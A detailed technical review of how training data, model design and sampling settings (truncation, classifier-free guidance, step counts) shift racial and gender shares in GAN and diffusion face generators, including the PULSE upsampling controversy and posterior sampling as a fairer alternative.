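In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023), Perera and Patel trained a diffusion model on all 28,760 Black and white faces in FairFace. The white share rose from 57% in the training data to 66% in an equally large set of generated faces. Sampling error is tiny with so many pictures. The race classifier was 97% accurate on real faces, so its mistakes would explain the rise only if it did much worse on generated ones. The share of men also rose, from 51% to 54%. In a model trained on FFHQ, where women are the majority, the share of women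 rose from 55% to 58%.

*Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the minority's share of generated images shrank as the network got deeper. Each encoding block in a diffusion network compresses the picture into a coarser summary, and the team trained models with two to six blocks. On a dataset of handwritten digits with 90% sixes and 10% nines, the two-block model came close to the training shares, while deeper models made fewer nines. On CelebA, where 41.7% of the faces are male, the male share of generated faces fell with every added block, from 40.3% with two blocks to 39.2%, 37.2%, 30.4% and 28.9% with six. A two-block model with about as many adjustable numbers as the six-block one gave 40.9%, so the size of the network does not explain the fall.

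Hakemi and colleagues compare a deep model to a vote among similar training pictures. If one picture decides and 10% of the pictures are nines, the result is a nine 10% of the time. If five random pictures vote, at least three must be nines to produce a nine, which happens only 0.9% of the time. They argue that more pictures take part in the vote when the summary is coarser. The analogy has some mathematics behind it, but nobody has shown that a trained face model works this way. Still, the CelebA result is a strong reason not to assume that diffusion models generate groups in the same proportions as their training data.

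| Model | Training pictures | Group | Share in training | Share in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2-ADA | FairFace, Black and white | Black | 20% | 20.7% |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | FFHQ, Black and white | Black | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| DCGAN | Engineering professors | Non-white | 24% | 1.3% |
| ProGAN | Engineering professors | Non-white | 24% | 11.3% |
| Diffusion | FairFace, Black and white | Black | 43% | 34% |
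| Diffusion, 2 blocks | CelebA | Male | 41.7% | 40.3% |
| Diffusion, 6 blocks | CelebA | Male | 41.7% | 28.9% |

### What could reconcile these results

Maluleke's team and Jain's may have reached different results because Jain's "non-white" category combines several groups, each less than 24% of the dataset, and a GAN may lose them one by one. The overall size of the minority does not explain the difference, since the datasets were of similar size and the minority made up 20% of Maluleke's and about 24% of Jain's.

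The models and their training differed far more. The discriminator in StyleGAN2-ADA processed 25 million training pictures, counting repeats, compared with about 860,000 for the models trained on professors. A model's design also affects the share of women among the faces it generates. Jain and colleagues used a commercial gender classifier on 5,000 faces from each of several GANs trained on the same data, in which 16.5% of the faces were women. The share of women fell to about 14.8% with ProGAN, 11.8% with DCGAN and 3.9% with AdaGAN, a design meant to prevent mode collapse.

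Perera and Patel used faces from the same collection as Maluleke's team, so the source of the pictures is not an obvious explanation there either. One possible cause is the sampler, the procedure that turns noise into a picture. Roos and colleagues found that changing it can alter how much a model amplifies bias, without retraining.

Another possibility is variation between training runs. Perera and Patel also trained diffusion models on gender-balanced sets of FFHQ faces. The output was mostly female with 300 and 10,000 pictures, mostly male with 1,000, and close to balanced with 700 and 5,000. Dataset size is unlikely to have such an irregular effect. If training the same model twice can change a share by several percentage points, a single model that goes from 57% to 66% is weaker evidence than one would expect from 28,760 generated faces.

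In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison and found smaller changes. They trained diffusion models on CelebA and used the same classifier to label real and generated faces, so that most of its mistakes would cancel out. With their largest model, the share of faces with a given attribute changed by an average of 0.7 points for clear-cut attributes and 3.3 points for attributes that vary by degree.

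Part of that gap comes from classifiers dividing a continuous range into categories. The more faces lie close to the line between two categories, the more a slight overall change in the pictures affects the count in each. Perceived race varies by degree for many faces, so a small shift in skin tone or lighting could look like a larger change in racial make-up.

Zhang and colleagues also saw larger shifts in a smaller diffusion model and in BigGAN, whose image-quality scores were similar to the large diffusion model's. Their smaller diffusion model had fewer channels in each layer, while Hakemi's team varied the number of blocks, so both findings can be right. Neither group's results support a simple rule that larger models are more or less faithful to their training data.

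### A discriminator that marks down Black men

A GAN's discriminator may also score groups differently for reasons other than their share of the training data. Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, studied a StyleGAN3 model that Nvidia had trained on FFHQ. They ranked the FFHQ pictures by how real the model's discriminator rated them. Human raters labelled 74 of the 100 highest-scoring faces as white and none as Black. Black faces were the largest group among the 100 lowest-scoring.

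The scores rose with brightness even though very bright pictures are rare in FFHQ, and several of the highest-scoring people had pink hair, so the scores did not simply follow what was common in the data. Grissom and colleagues then tested 1,043 photographs of Asian, Black and white people from an image search. White men with short hair scored highest, and Black men with long hair scored lowest. Scores for women differed much less, although long hair lowered them for Black women. The search terms for Black men differed from the others and included one for locs, so hairstyle and the type of photograph may account for some of the gap.

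In theory, the discriminator's score for a face should depend on whether the generator makes too many or too few faces of that kind, not on how common the face is. A low score for Black men would then mean the generator makes too many of them. It seems more likely that the discriminator is inaccurate on these faces.

Grissom and colleagues argue that a biased discriminator will produce a biased generator, but they did not measure the generator's output. StyleGAN3 has the same discriminator design as StyleGAN2, and the FFHQ model that Maluleke's team tested kept its share of Black faces despite any bias in its discriminator. The discriminator's low scores could still affect which Black faces the generator makes, for example by making long hair or dark lighting less common, and counting faces by race would not show this.

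### When privacy protection adds noise

Some developers train generators under differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's picture can affect the model. For any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one picture, and any set S of possible results, the training method M must satisfy

P(M(X) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(X′) ∈ S) + δ

where δ is a tiny allowance and a smaller ε means stricter privacy. At ε = 1, one picture can multiply the probability of a result by at most about 2.7, apart from that allowance. At ε = 10 the limit is about 22,000.

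The usual way to limit what a model reveals about individual training pictures is to cap each picture's influence on a training step and then add random noise. In a batch of 8,192, a group that makes up 4% of the data has about 328 pictures and everyone else has about 7,864. The noise is the same for both, so it should drown out the smaller group's contribution first.

Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, trained a diffusion model on 100,000 computer-rendered faces, then adapted it to FairFace or CelebA without differential privacy and with it, at ε = 10 and ε = 1. They trained classifiers on the generated faces and tested them on real photographs. For each category, they recorded how much the classifiers' AUC (1 for a perfect classifier, 0.5 for guessing) fell when the model was adapted with privacy rather than without it.

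On FairFace at ε = 10, rarer categories lost more. The correlation between a category's share and its loss was −0.73, so share accounts for about half of the variation in loss. But the categories included age bands and genders as well as races, and FairFace's seven racial groups are roughly equal in size. Most of the differences in share are therefore between ages and genders, and the result is weak evidence about rare racial groups. Latino faces lost more than 20% even though they make up over 15% of the collection.

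The correlation disappeared at ε = 1, where it was 0.02. The average AUC on FairFace had fallen from 0.87 without privacy to 0.51, so the classifiers were almost guessing for everyone, and little variation remained for share to explain. CelebA at ε = 10 is a better counterexample, because the average AUC was still 0.79 but the correlation was only −0.08. Smiling, one of the more common attributes, was among those whose AUC fell substantially. Archbold and colleagues suggest that noise more easily destroys features confined to a small part of the face.

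A group's share of the training data alone therefore predicts well how many of its faces a well-trained StyleGAN2-ADA will make without truncation, but it is a poor guide to other models. A group that made up 20% of the training data kept its share in StyleGAN2-ADA's output, while in DCGAN's output another group's share fell by more than nine-tenths from about 24%. None of these studies varied a racial group's share below 20%, and the only figure for a much smaller group is for Black faces in FFHQ. There is no comparable test for groups as rare as Southeast Asian faces in CelebA, for which the theory predicts the worst losses and the most copying.

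## How sampling settings change each group's share

A trained generator's sampling settings change how often each group appears in its pictures. People usually choose these settings to get cleaner pictures or to get them faster. Most of the evidence comes from diffusion models, but the clearest result on race comes from a GAN.

### Truncation

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) introduced the "truncation trick" for BigGAN, which draws every number in a latent code from a bell curve centred on zero. Truncation redraws any number further from zero than a chosen threshold. This tends to make each picture look better, but the pictures vary less.

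StyleGAN converts its random code into a second code before it draws the face, and Karras and colleagues apply truncation to that second code:

new code = average code + ψ × (code − average code)

With ψ = 1 nothing changes. With ψ = 0.5 every code moves halfway to the average, and with ψ = 0 the generator always produces the same image, which for FFHQ is roughly an average face. The name "truncation" is a little misleading, as *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) notes, because the formula cuts nothing off. Truncation removes almost all visible flaws, such as flower-like patches on people's heads.

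The average code is taken over all codes, so it lies close to the common kinds of face and far from the rare ones. As a simplified example, suppose a single direction in the latent space determines whether viewers see a face as Black. Codes along it follow a bell curve, and only the 4% that lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the average give Black faces. With ψ = 0.75, a code has to start 2.33 standard deviations above the average to end up beyond 1.75, and only 1% do. With ψ = 0.5, it has to start 3.5 standard deviations above, which happens about once in 4,300 draws. The few Black faces that remain also lie nearer the boundary, so they may look more like the majority than they did before. If 80% of the faces were Black to begin with, ψ = 0.5 would raise their share to about 95%.

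Maluleke and colleagues found this pattern in real generators. Online workers labelled 4% of the FFHQ model's faces as Black without truncation and 0% at ψ = 0.5, while the white share rose. The team also ran its race classifier on 110,000 more faces, at eleven values of ψ from 0 to 1. Truncation increased the Black share in the model whose training faces were 80% Black, so it favours whichever group is more common in the training data.

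Maluleke and colleagues suggest balancing the training data to limit the problem. That may work for mild truncation, but it can't work as the truncation parameter ψ approaches zero, because all the pictures then show nearly the same face, and a viewer or classifier will put that face in one category.

Raters preferred the FFHQ model's faces at ψ = 0.5 to its untruncated ones in 58.7% of comparisons, which gives people a reason to use truncation. The raters' preference for white faces explains little of this result. Even if every truncated face were white, and raters marked down all other faces as much as they did Black ones in real photographs, that would account for only about 1.6 of the 8.7 percentage points above an even split. Maluleke and colleagues note that public demonstrations of generators often use truncation, so the faces people see there can be less diverse than the model's untruncated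 output.

Truncation also works with text prompts. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) pulls each code towards both the overall average and the average of 16 codes for the same prompt. By the same reasoning, this should favour the most common kind of face for that prompt.

### Classifier-free guidance

Most text-to-image diffusion models use classifier-free guidance to make pictures fit the prompt better. During training, the prompt is sometimes missing, so the network learns to work both with and without one. When it makes a picture, it computes both scores at each step and exaggerates the difference:

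guided score = score without prompt + g × (score with prompt − score without prompt)

Here g is the guidance scale. At g = 1, the score without the prompt cancels out, so guidance is off. The formula has the same form as truncation, but a g above 1 moves away from the average, while a ψ below 1 moves towards it. Even so, *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* reports that guidance and truncation have similar measured effects.

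Papers number the classifier-free guidance scale differently. For all the scales given below, guidance is off at 1. Roos and colleagues write the formula so that guidance is off at 0, so their 6.5 is the same setting as 7.5 here, the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

A small example shows what guidance might do to two groups. At scale g, guidance aims roughly for pictures in proportion to

p(picture | prompt)^g × p(picture)^(1 − g)

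If race is the only thing that the prompt affects, the odds of a Black face against a white one become

odds at scale g = (odds without prompt) × (odds with prompt / odds without prompt)^g

Suppose the model makes 4% Black and 96% white faces without a prompt, which gives odds of 1 to 24. A prompt for a singer raises the Black share to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, which are six times as high. At g = 2 the odds are 1/24 × 6² = 1.5, and 60% of the faces are Black. Three different prompts would give these Black shares:

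| Scale 1 (off) | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 20% | 60% | 90% | 99.7% |

Black faces are in the minority at scale 1 in all three rows, but as the scale increases, their share falls in one row, stays the same in another and rises in the third. The change depends on whether the prompt makes Black faces more or less common than they are without it.

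Real models don't follow these numbers closely, because a prompt changes many things besides race and guidance does not sample exactly from its target distribution. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, attribute this sampling error to the fact that guidance combines two noisy distributions at each step, which gives a different result from combining the clean distributions and then adding noise.

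### Faces and coloured digits under guidance

Roos and colleagues varied the guidance scale for a diffusion model trained on BFFHQ, a version of FFHQ with mostly young women and old men. The bias ratio, the share of faces that fit this pattern, rose with the scale. It also rose for handwritten digits on red and green backgrounds, where each digit usually came with one colour. The ratio was below the training data's with weak guidance and few steps, and above it with strong guidance.

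For the faces, it is hard to tell how much of this is amplification, because the paper gives BFFHQ's training ratio as 95% in the main text and appendix but 99.5% in the caption of the guidance plot. The output ratio rises with guidance either way, but an output ratio of 97% would be amplification from 95% and a reduction from 99.5%. If the training ratio is 99.5%, amplification can add at most half a percentage point, and a gender labeller that is wrong about one face in a hundred could hide all of it. The digits are better evidence about amplification, since software reads their colours directly from the pixels.

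In a version with ten digits and ten colours, most nines in the training data had a grey background, but the grey nines disappeared under strong guidance. Roos and colleagues think this happened because guidance pushed the pictures away from the middle of the colour range, where grey lies. They treated the result as a reason not to use the ten-colour set for studying guidance.

### Guidance does not always favour the majority

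Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separate the bias already in the model from the bias that guidance adds:

total bias = (share at this scale − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share)

They call the first bracket guidance bias and the second model bias. For an ordinary model the reference is guidance off.

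The first test used digits coloured red or green, with the red share of the training images ranging from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. With guidance off, the generated shares differed from the training shares by about two percentage points. The gap widened as the guidance scale rose, and about two thirds of the change occurred between the two lowest scales tested. Someone who compares only high settings, such as 7.5 and 12.5, could easily conclude that guidance hardly matters, because most of its effect occurs at lower settings.

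Kim and colleagues ran another digit experiment with classifier guidance, an older method in which a separate classifier pushes each image towards its label. When they kept the diffusion model the same but swapped the classifier for one trained on digits with the colours reversed, the shares moved the opposite way. The guidance therefore set the direction of the shift, regardless of which colour was in the majority.

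They also tried classifier guidance on CelebA faces, where a scale of 0 turns guidance off. Between 0 and 13, the share of women varied by 20.6 percentage points for "smiling" and 39.2 for "blond hair". Some of this variation comes from following the label rather than from bias added by guidance. At 0 the model doesn't use the label, and blond people in CelebA are mostly women, so a model that follows the "blond hair" label correctly should generate more women.

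### Jobs and gender

The larger tests concern gender in text-to-image systems. Kim and colleagues asked for face photos of people in 33 occupations, at five guidance scales. With FLUX.2 klein, across scales from 1 to 5, the highest and lowest shares of women for each occupation differed by 15.9 percentage points on average.

They then compared low and high guidance scales for 25 occupations with US workforce statistics, using four wordings of the prompt for each. In FLUX.2, higher guidance increased the share of men for 50 of the 52 prompts about mostly male occupations, but increased the share of women for only 19 of the 48 prompts about mostly female occupations. In Stable Diffusion 3, the two rates were much closer, at 39 of 52 and 34 of 48.

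Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models draw without a prompt. The break-even point of their fitted curves is about 63% women in FLUX.2. Occupations that started above that point gained women as guidance rose, while those that started below it lost them, even if women were in the majority at first. This suggests that the model draws more women than men when it has no prompt, so moving from no prompt to "engineer" or "cook" mostly shifts its output towards men.

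To check this, Kim and colleagues altered the empty prompt so that it leaned more towards men. The break-even point moved to about 50% in FLUX.2, and from 61% to 52% in Stable Diffusion 3. This is good evidence for the explanation, because changing the supposed cause changed the effect as predicted. It doesn't explain why the models lean towards women in the first place. Their training data is not public, and the researchers can only suggest that someone may have rebalanced the data or the training objective. If so, an attempt to include more women could have reduced their share at the scales people normally use.

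The prompts "A portrait photo of a" and "A photo of the face of a" are equally neutral, but they can give quite different shares of women for the same occupation. If those shares are on opposite sides of the break-even point, guidance will push them further apart.

### The evidence on race

Only two of the tests described here deal with race: Maluleke and colleagues' test of truncation, and a smaller experiment in which Kim and colleagues sorted Stable Diffusion 3's faces into White, Black, Asian and Indian. The rest concern gender, colours or scenes.

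Kim and colleagues compared the racial mix of the faces generated for each occupation at different guidance scales. Between the two scales that differed most for each occupation, an average of 20.2% of the faces would have had to change group for the mixes to match. Some of that difference is chance, since they made only 100 pictures per occupation at each scale in each of three runs, and the largest of several random differences can easily be a few points. The labels are also uncertain, because a general-purpose image classifier assigned every face to one of the four groups, even when its confidence was low, and there was no category for Latino or Middle Eastern faces.

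The direction of the change varied by occupation. For "author", the majority's share grew while a minority's shrank; for "singer" and "scientist", a minority's share grew while the majority's shrank; and for "photographer", two groups' shares grew.

This partly answers whether guidance increases the majority group's share as truncation does, a question Maluleke and colleagues left open in 2022. Guidance often does, but not reliably. Auditors who find too few Black faces for one prompt at a high guidance scale therefore can't assume that a lower scale would give more.

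### How guidance loses variety

Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-Wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, analyze how guidance acts at each stage of denoising. They assume that the images for a prompt form several bell-shaped clusters. At first, noise blurs the clusters together, and the score points towards their average, weighted by each cluster's share of the images.

If two clusters are centred at −4 and 4, and the one at 4 holds 4% of the pictures, their weighted average is −3.68, very close to the large cluster. In Jin and colleagues' analysis, a guidance scale of 3 pulls early samples towards three times that average, about −11, which is further from the small cluster.

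Once the noise has fallen enough for the clusters to separate, guidance has little effect on which cluster a sample ends up in. The small cluster is surrounded by a region from which every sample will reach it, and this region is the same at any guidance scale. However, few samples enter the region, because guidance has already pulled most of them away from it. In the last stage, guidance draws the samples within each cluster closer together.

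Guidance always favours the larger cluster in the theory because the theory assumes that the pictures without a prompt average zero, midway between these two clusters. If their average were −3.9, even closer to the large cluster than the prompt's own average, guidance would push pictures towards the small cluster instead. The theory does not conflict with Kim and colleagues' results, but its assumption excludes the cases in which a minority gains.

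Jin and colleagues checked the first stage with the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean". Weak guidance early on gave more varied layouts and colours than strong guidance throughout. To check the last stage, they started several pictures of a futuristic city from the same noise, disturbed them slightly halfway, and compared weak and strong guidance for the remaining steps. The average squared difference between the pictures was 0.0025 with strong guidance and 0.0103 with weak guidance.

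These are single examples, and none involves groups of people. If the last stage works the same way for portraits, faces within each group would look more alike at high scales, and each group's share would not show this.

Pfrommer and colleagues reach a more moderate conclusion. They also assume that a prompt's pictures form clusters, and that the pictures the model makes without a prompt form one bell curve. From these assumptions they derive an exact formula for what guidance produces. In this formula, guidance moves the clusters further from the centre and concentrates the samples around the picture the model would make if its starting noise were zero everywhere. The concentration is limited however high the guidance scale goes, so pictures from the other clusters still appear.

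A test of the prediction on FLUX.2 klein used prompts that produced two kinds of picture about equally often, such as an animal facing left or right. As the scale rose from 1 to 12, the kind that matched the central picture became more common, but the other kind still appeared. The main chart shows only the five prompts with the largest increases, so the usual effect is presumably smaller.

These prompts started near an even split, so guidance had hardly any majority to amplify. Similarly, a face prompt that produces two racial groups equally often with guidance off might still favour one of them at normal guidance scales, though nobody has tested this.

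### Step count and injected noise

A diffusion model can turn noise into a picture in a few large steps or many small ones. Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" with between 6 and 250 steps. The share of men rose with the number of steps, from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. The margin of error is about one percentage point even at 250 steps, where they had only 673 usable pictures.

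Picture quality improved with the first few extra sampling steps and then levelled off, while the share of men among the generated lawyers kept rising. The test shows that the number of steps affects this share. It doesn't show whether the model amplifies the bias in its training data, because the share of men among lawyers in that data is unknown.

Roos and colleagues suggest that large steps cause numerical errors early on, which send some samples towards rarer kinds of picture, and that later steps repair the pictures without undoing this change. This would explain why using few steps also reduced the bias on BFFHQ and the coloured digits, but they did not test the explanation directly.

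Some samplers add fresh noise as they generate a picture. With coloured digits, more of this noise meant more bias towards the majority, although the team had expected it to produce more rare pictures. Their explanation is that most paths from noise to picture lead to the majority, so a random jump between paths is more likely to land on a majority path.

In theory, samplers with and without added noise should produce the same distribution if the scores are exact and the steps are tiny. The difference between their outputs must therefore come from errors in the network or from the step size.

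The timing of the noise also mattered. On a scale that runs from 80 at the start to 0 for the finished picture, noise added above 40 or below 5 had almost no effect on the digits' colours, because the colour is not yet determined above 40 and is already fixed by 5.

In the small digit models, the number of sampling steps changed the groups' shares only when the sampler added noise, but in the images of lawyers it changed them even without added noise. The explanations do not cover this difference.

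One model can give different shares under different sampling settings, so it is unclear which share reflects what the model learned. Roos and colleagues argue for the share at a very large number of steps, where numerical errors are smallest. This is sensible for studying the model, but users will see the shares their own settings produce.

Checking many settings takes a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues' test of gender in 33 occupations required 49,500 pictures for each model, with only five guidance scales. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes reducing the computation by learning a simplified model of the sampling process and using it to estimate the group shares at different scales.

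## Why a blurred minority face is rebuilt as a majority face

PULSE, the tool that turned a blurred photo of Barack Obama into a white man's face, searches the latent space for a new face that would look like the blurred picture when shrunk, rather than sharpening the picture itself.

### How PULSE finds a face

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, produced portraits of 1024 by 1024 pixels from inputs as small as 16 by 16. Each input pixel then stands for a block of 4,096 output pixels and gives only the block's overall colour. Earlier methods trained a network to get as close as possible to the original pixels on average. When many faces fit the input, the safest answer of that kind is a blend of them, which looks blurred. Menon and colleagues wanted sharp faces, so they accepted any realistic face that matches the input when shrunk. They measure the mismatch with a downscaling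 loss:

loss(z) = ‖shrink(G(z)) − y‖

Here z is a latent code, G(z) is the face that StyleGAN generates from it, y is the input, and the bars stand for the total difference between the two small pictures.

The search begins with a random code. A code of 512 numbers drawn from bell curves almost always lies about √512, or 22.6, from zero, so PULSE only searches codes at that distance. It generates a face from the code, shrinks it, computes the loss and moves the code slightly to lower the loss. It returns the face it reaches after 100 such steps, which take about five seconds. StyleGAN normally feeds the same code to all 18 of its layers, but PULSE lets the 18 copies differ slightly because a single code seldom gave a good match.

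Menon and colleagues show several generated faces that look like different people but become the same picture when shrunk. *Depixellation?*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, describes giving PULSE a pixelated image of a plush giraffe, from which it produced a human face.

The loss has no term for race or for how common a face is, so the imbalance probably enters through the starting point and the surrounding latent space. A random code for a generator trained on FFHQ usually gives a white face, and the search changes that face only as much as needed to match the input. Dimmer light or a tan can darken the pixels enough, so the search may reach a matching white face before it comes close to a Black one. This explanation is inferred from the design of the search, and Menon and colleagues did not test it by tracing the search paths.

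### The dispute over data and algorithm

After the Obama picture spread in June 2020, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He added that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on a dataset from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to dataset bias. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) recounts the week of argument that followed.

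LeCun and Gebru were partly arguing about different things. LeCun said his remark concerned this one system, and later listed the model's design, its objective and its deployment as further causes of bias. Gebru was also talking about social and structural problems, which a more varied dataset would not remove. David Ha, a Google researcher, objected that methods will absorb bias as long as the field measures progress on biased benchmarks.

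PULSE illustrates Ha's point. Menon and colleagues tested it on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution collection of celebrity photos that is almost 90% white. AI Weirdness points out that a method could do terribly on everyone else and still count as the state of the art. Forty raters gave PULSE's faces an average quality score of 3.60 out of 5, close to the 3.74 for real photographs. But they were rating image quality, so a convincing face could score highly even if it showed the wrong person.

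The Gradient's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020) collects many of the technical arguments against blaming the data alone. The researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi wrote that a system trained on the whole American population with squared error would make almost everyone look white, while absolute error might make more people look Black. The choice of error measure does matter, but his example seems to be backwards. Minimising squared error gives the average of the possible answers, and minimising absolute error gives the median. If 80% of the possible values for a pixel are light and 20% are dark, the median is light, while the average is darker. The argument also doesn't apply directly to PULSE, which doesn't average faces.

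The artist Mario Klingemann used the same StyleGAN model but started the search from different random codes, and got more non-white faces from the same pixelated Obama, according to The Verge. The model could therefore produce non-white faces from that image, but a few pictures made from one portrait can't show how often it would.

### What the revised paper tested

The original version of *PULSE* (2020) reported no practical sign that the generator left out part of the range of human faces. During the dispute, Menon and colleagues added a section on bias, and the revised version considers four possible causes.

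One possible explanation is that StyleGAN places the faces of people of colour in sparse parts of its latent space, which PULSE might exclude because it searches only at a fixed distance from zero. Menon and colleagues tried other distances and saw no effect. This test would miss the problem if such faces took up only a small part of the space at every distance.

Failed searches are unlikely to be the main reason minority faces are rebuilt as majority ones. The code first released returned a face even when it had found no good match, so Menon and colleagues measured how often the search succeeded. They ran PULSE five times on each of 100 FairFace pictures per group. It found a face that matched the input in 79.2% of runs for Black faces, 83.4% for white faces and between 87.0% and 90.2% for the other five groups. The gap between Black and white faces is within the margin of error, and the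 search failed more often for white faces than for the other five groups.

In these percentages, a search counts as a success if the pixels matched, even if it turned a Black person white. No model was retrained. A newsletter article, *Image Resolution in Black and White*, wrongly reported the percentages as PULSE's accuracy on race after retraining on more diverse data.

A third possibility is that the latent space contains plenty of suitable faces but the search misses them. Menon and colleagues tried many random starts and again saw no effect, which is hard to reconcile with Klingemann's result. However, they give no figures for this test, and Klingemann's search differed from theirs.

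The remaining possible cause was StyleGAN itself. The revised *PULSE* cites a study by Salminen and colleagues in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white and 10.1% Black, and suggests that StyleGAN may be more likely to generate white faces. This is surely part of the explanation. But if PULSE ignored its input and returned a random StyleGAN face, more than a quarter of the results would not be white. If nearly everyone comes out white, as in LeCun's account, PULSE must be increasing the white majority that StyleGAN already produces.

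### Why the most probable answer is always the majority

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, show how this can happen. In their example, 80% of the animals are dogs and 20% are cats. The pictures are so blurred that even the most cat-like one is at most twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule,

p(dog | picture) ≥ (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

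A dog remains at least twice as probable as a cat, however cat-like the picture is. A method that tries to be right as often as possible will therefore always return a dog, which is correct for 80% of the animals but wrong for every cat.

The same rule is simpler in odds:

odds after seeing the picture = odds before × strength of the evidence

Maluleke and colleagues estimate that 69% of the faces in FFHQ are white and 4% are Black, so the odds of a white face against a Black one are 17.25 to 1 before the picture is considered. The picture must therefore fit a Black face more than 17.25 times as well as a white one for "Black" to be more likely. If it fits ten times as well, the chance of a Black face is still only 37%. The 4% comes from a small sample, so the true threshold could be anywhere from about 13 to 24.

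A very small picture still shows roughly how dark the face is, but a white face in dim light can produce similar pixels to a brown face in bright light. Shrinking the picture first removes the finer features that might distinguish the two. With a larger input, the evidence can easily exceed 17.25 to 1.

### Drawing an answer at random

Posterior sampling draws a reconstruction at random in proportion to its posterior probability. For the most cat-like picture in the example, it would return a cat one time in three.

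Suppose 1,000 blurred pictures show 200 cats and 800 dogs, and each picture suggests the right animal two times in three. A method that always picks the more likely animal reconstructs every picture as a dog, so it gets all 200 cats wrong and all 800 dogs right. Posterior sampling, which picks each animal as often as its probability given the picture, gets about 148 cats and 148 dogs wrong. Accuracy falls from 80% to about 70%, but about 52 cats are now correctly reconstructed as cats.

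Jalal and colleagues carry out the sampling with Langevin dynamics, which repeats this step:

new code = old code + γ × (slope of log p(code | picture)) + √(2γ) × random noise

γ is a small step size. The slope works like a diffusion model's score, but it points towards codes that fit the picture better as well as being more likely under the generator. Because of the added noise, each code turns up about as often as its posterior probability says it should, given enough small steps. Jalal and colleagues took 1,500 steps.

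They compared this method with PULSE on cats and dogs. They trained StyleGAN2 generators on three mixes of animal portraits and used the same generators for both methods, so only the search differed. They matched the test animals to each generator's training mix, shrank the pictures to between one pixel and 8 by 8, and had a classifier count how many came back as the wrong animal:

| Training mix | Test animals | Input | PULSE: cats wrong | PULSE: dogs wrong | Posterior sampling: cats wrong | Posterior sampling: dogs wrong |
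|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats | 125 cats, 500 dogs | 1×1 | 113 | 58 | 102 | 106 |
| 20% cats | 125 cats, 500 dogs | 8×8 | 101 | 10 | 70 | 59 |
| 80% cats | 500 cats, 125 dogs | 1×1 | 0 | 125 | 115 | 96 |
| 80% cats | 500 cats, 125 dogs | 8×8 | 1 | 123 | 71 | 94 |
| 50% cats | 500 cats, 500 dogs | 1×1 | 319 | 183 | 245 | 261 |
| 50% cats | 500 cats, 500 dogs | 8×8 | 160 | 179 | 119 | 146 |

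With 20% cats in the training data, PULSE turned 81% of the cats into dogs at 8 by 8 pixels, but only 2% of the dogs into cats. With 80% cats, it turned 98% of the dogs into cats and only one cat in 500 into a dog. The group that is rare in the training data is therefore the one more often rebuilt as the other, as LeCun's remark about Senegal implied. But posterior sampling with the same generators spread its errors much more evenly, so PULSE's algorithm also contributed to the imbalance.

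The one-pixel results are a useful check on the sampler. A single pixel contains almost no information, so with 20% cats, posterior sampling should return a cat about 20% of the time, whatever the input. The sampler should therefore get about 100 cats and 100 dogs wrong, and it got 102 and 106 wrong.

### Where PULSE departs from the most probable answer

The results don't quite fit the idea that PULSE simply returns the most probable face. With 20% cats and a one-pixel input, a method that did so would return a dog nearly every time. PULSE returned 70 cats among 625 animals, 58 of them in place of dogs. Cats were thus 11% of the output, about halfway between zero and the 20% that chance would give.

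PULSE also makes too many mistakes to have been picking the likelier animal consistently. On average, no method can make fewer errors than one that always picks the likelier animal. With the balanced generator and 8-by-8 inputs, PULSE got 339 of 1,000 animals wrong, while posterior sampling got 265 wrong.

The reason is that PULSE follows one path from one random start and stops at whatever it finds, without comparing the total probability of all matching cats with that of all matching dogs. A different start can therefore lead to a different answer. In the balanced one-pixel test, 64% of its answers were dogs, compared with 48% for posterior sampling from the same generator. Evidently, a search can produce one group more often even when the training data are balanced.

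The calculation with the 80/20 prior therefore explains why a method designed for accuracy eliminates minority faces from its output. PULSE nearly eliminates them too, but through a different mechanism.

### Four meanings of fair reconstruction

Jalal and colleagues define four conditions that a reconstruction method might meet. In the formulas, x is the original face, x̂ is the reconstruction, y is the blurred picture, and A and B are any two groups.

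Representation demographic parity requires the same success rate for every group:

P(x̂ in A | x in A) = P(x̂ in B | x in B)

In the 20%-cat test at 8 by 8 pixels, PULSE rebuilt 19% of cats as cats and 98% of dogs as dogs. Posterior sampling did so for 44% of cats and 88% of dogs, so it also fails this condition.

Proportional representation requires each group to have the same share of the reconstructions as of the originals:

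P(x̂ in A) = P(x in A)

Cats made up 20% of the test animals. They made up 5% of PULSE's output and 18% of the posterior samples.

Conditional proportional representation requires this to hold for every blurred picture separately:

P(x̂ in A | y) = P(x in A | y)

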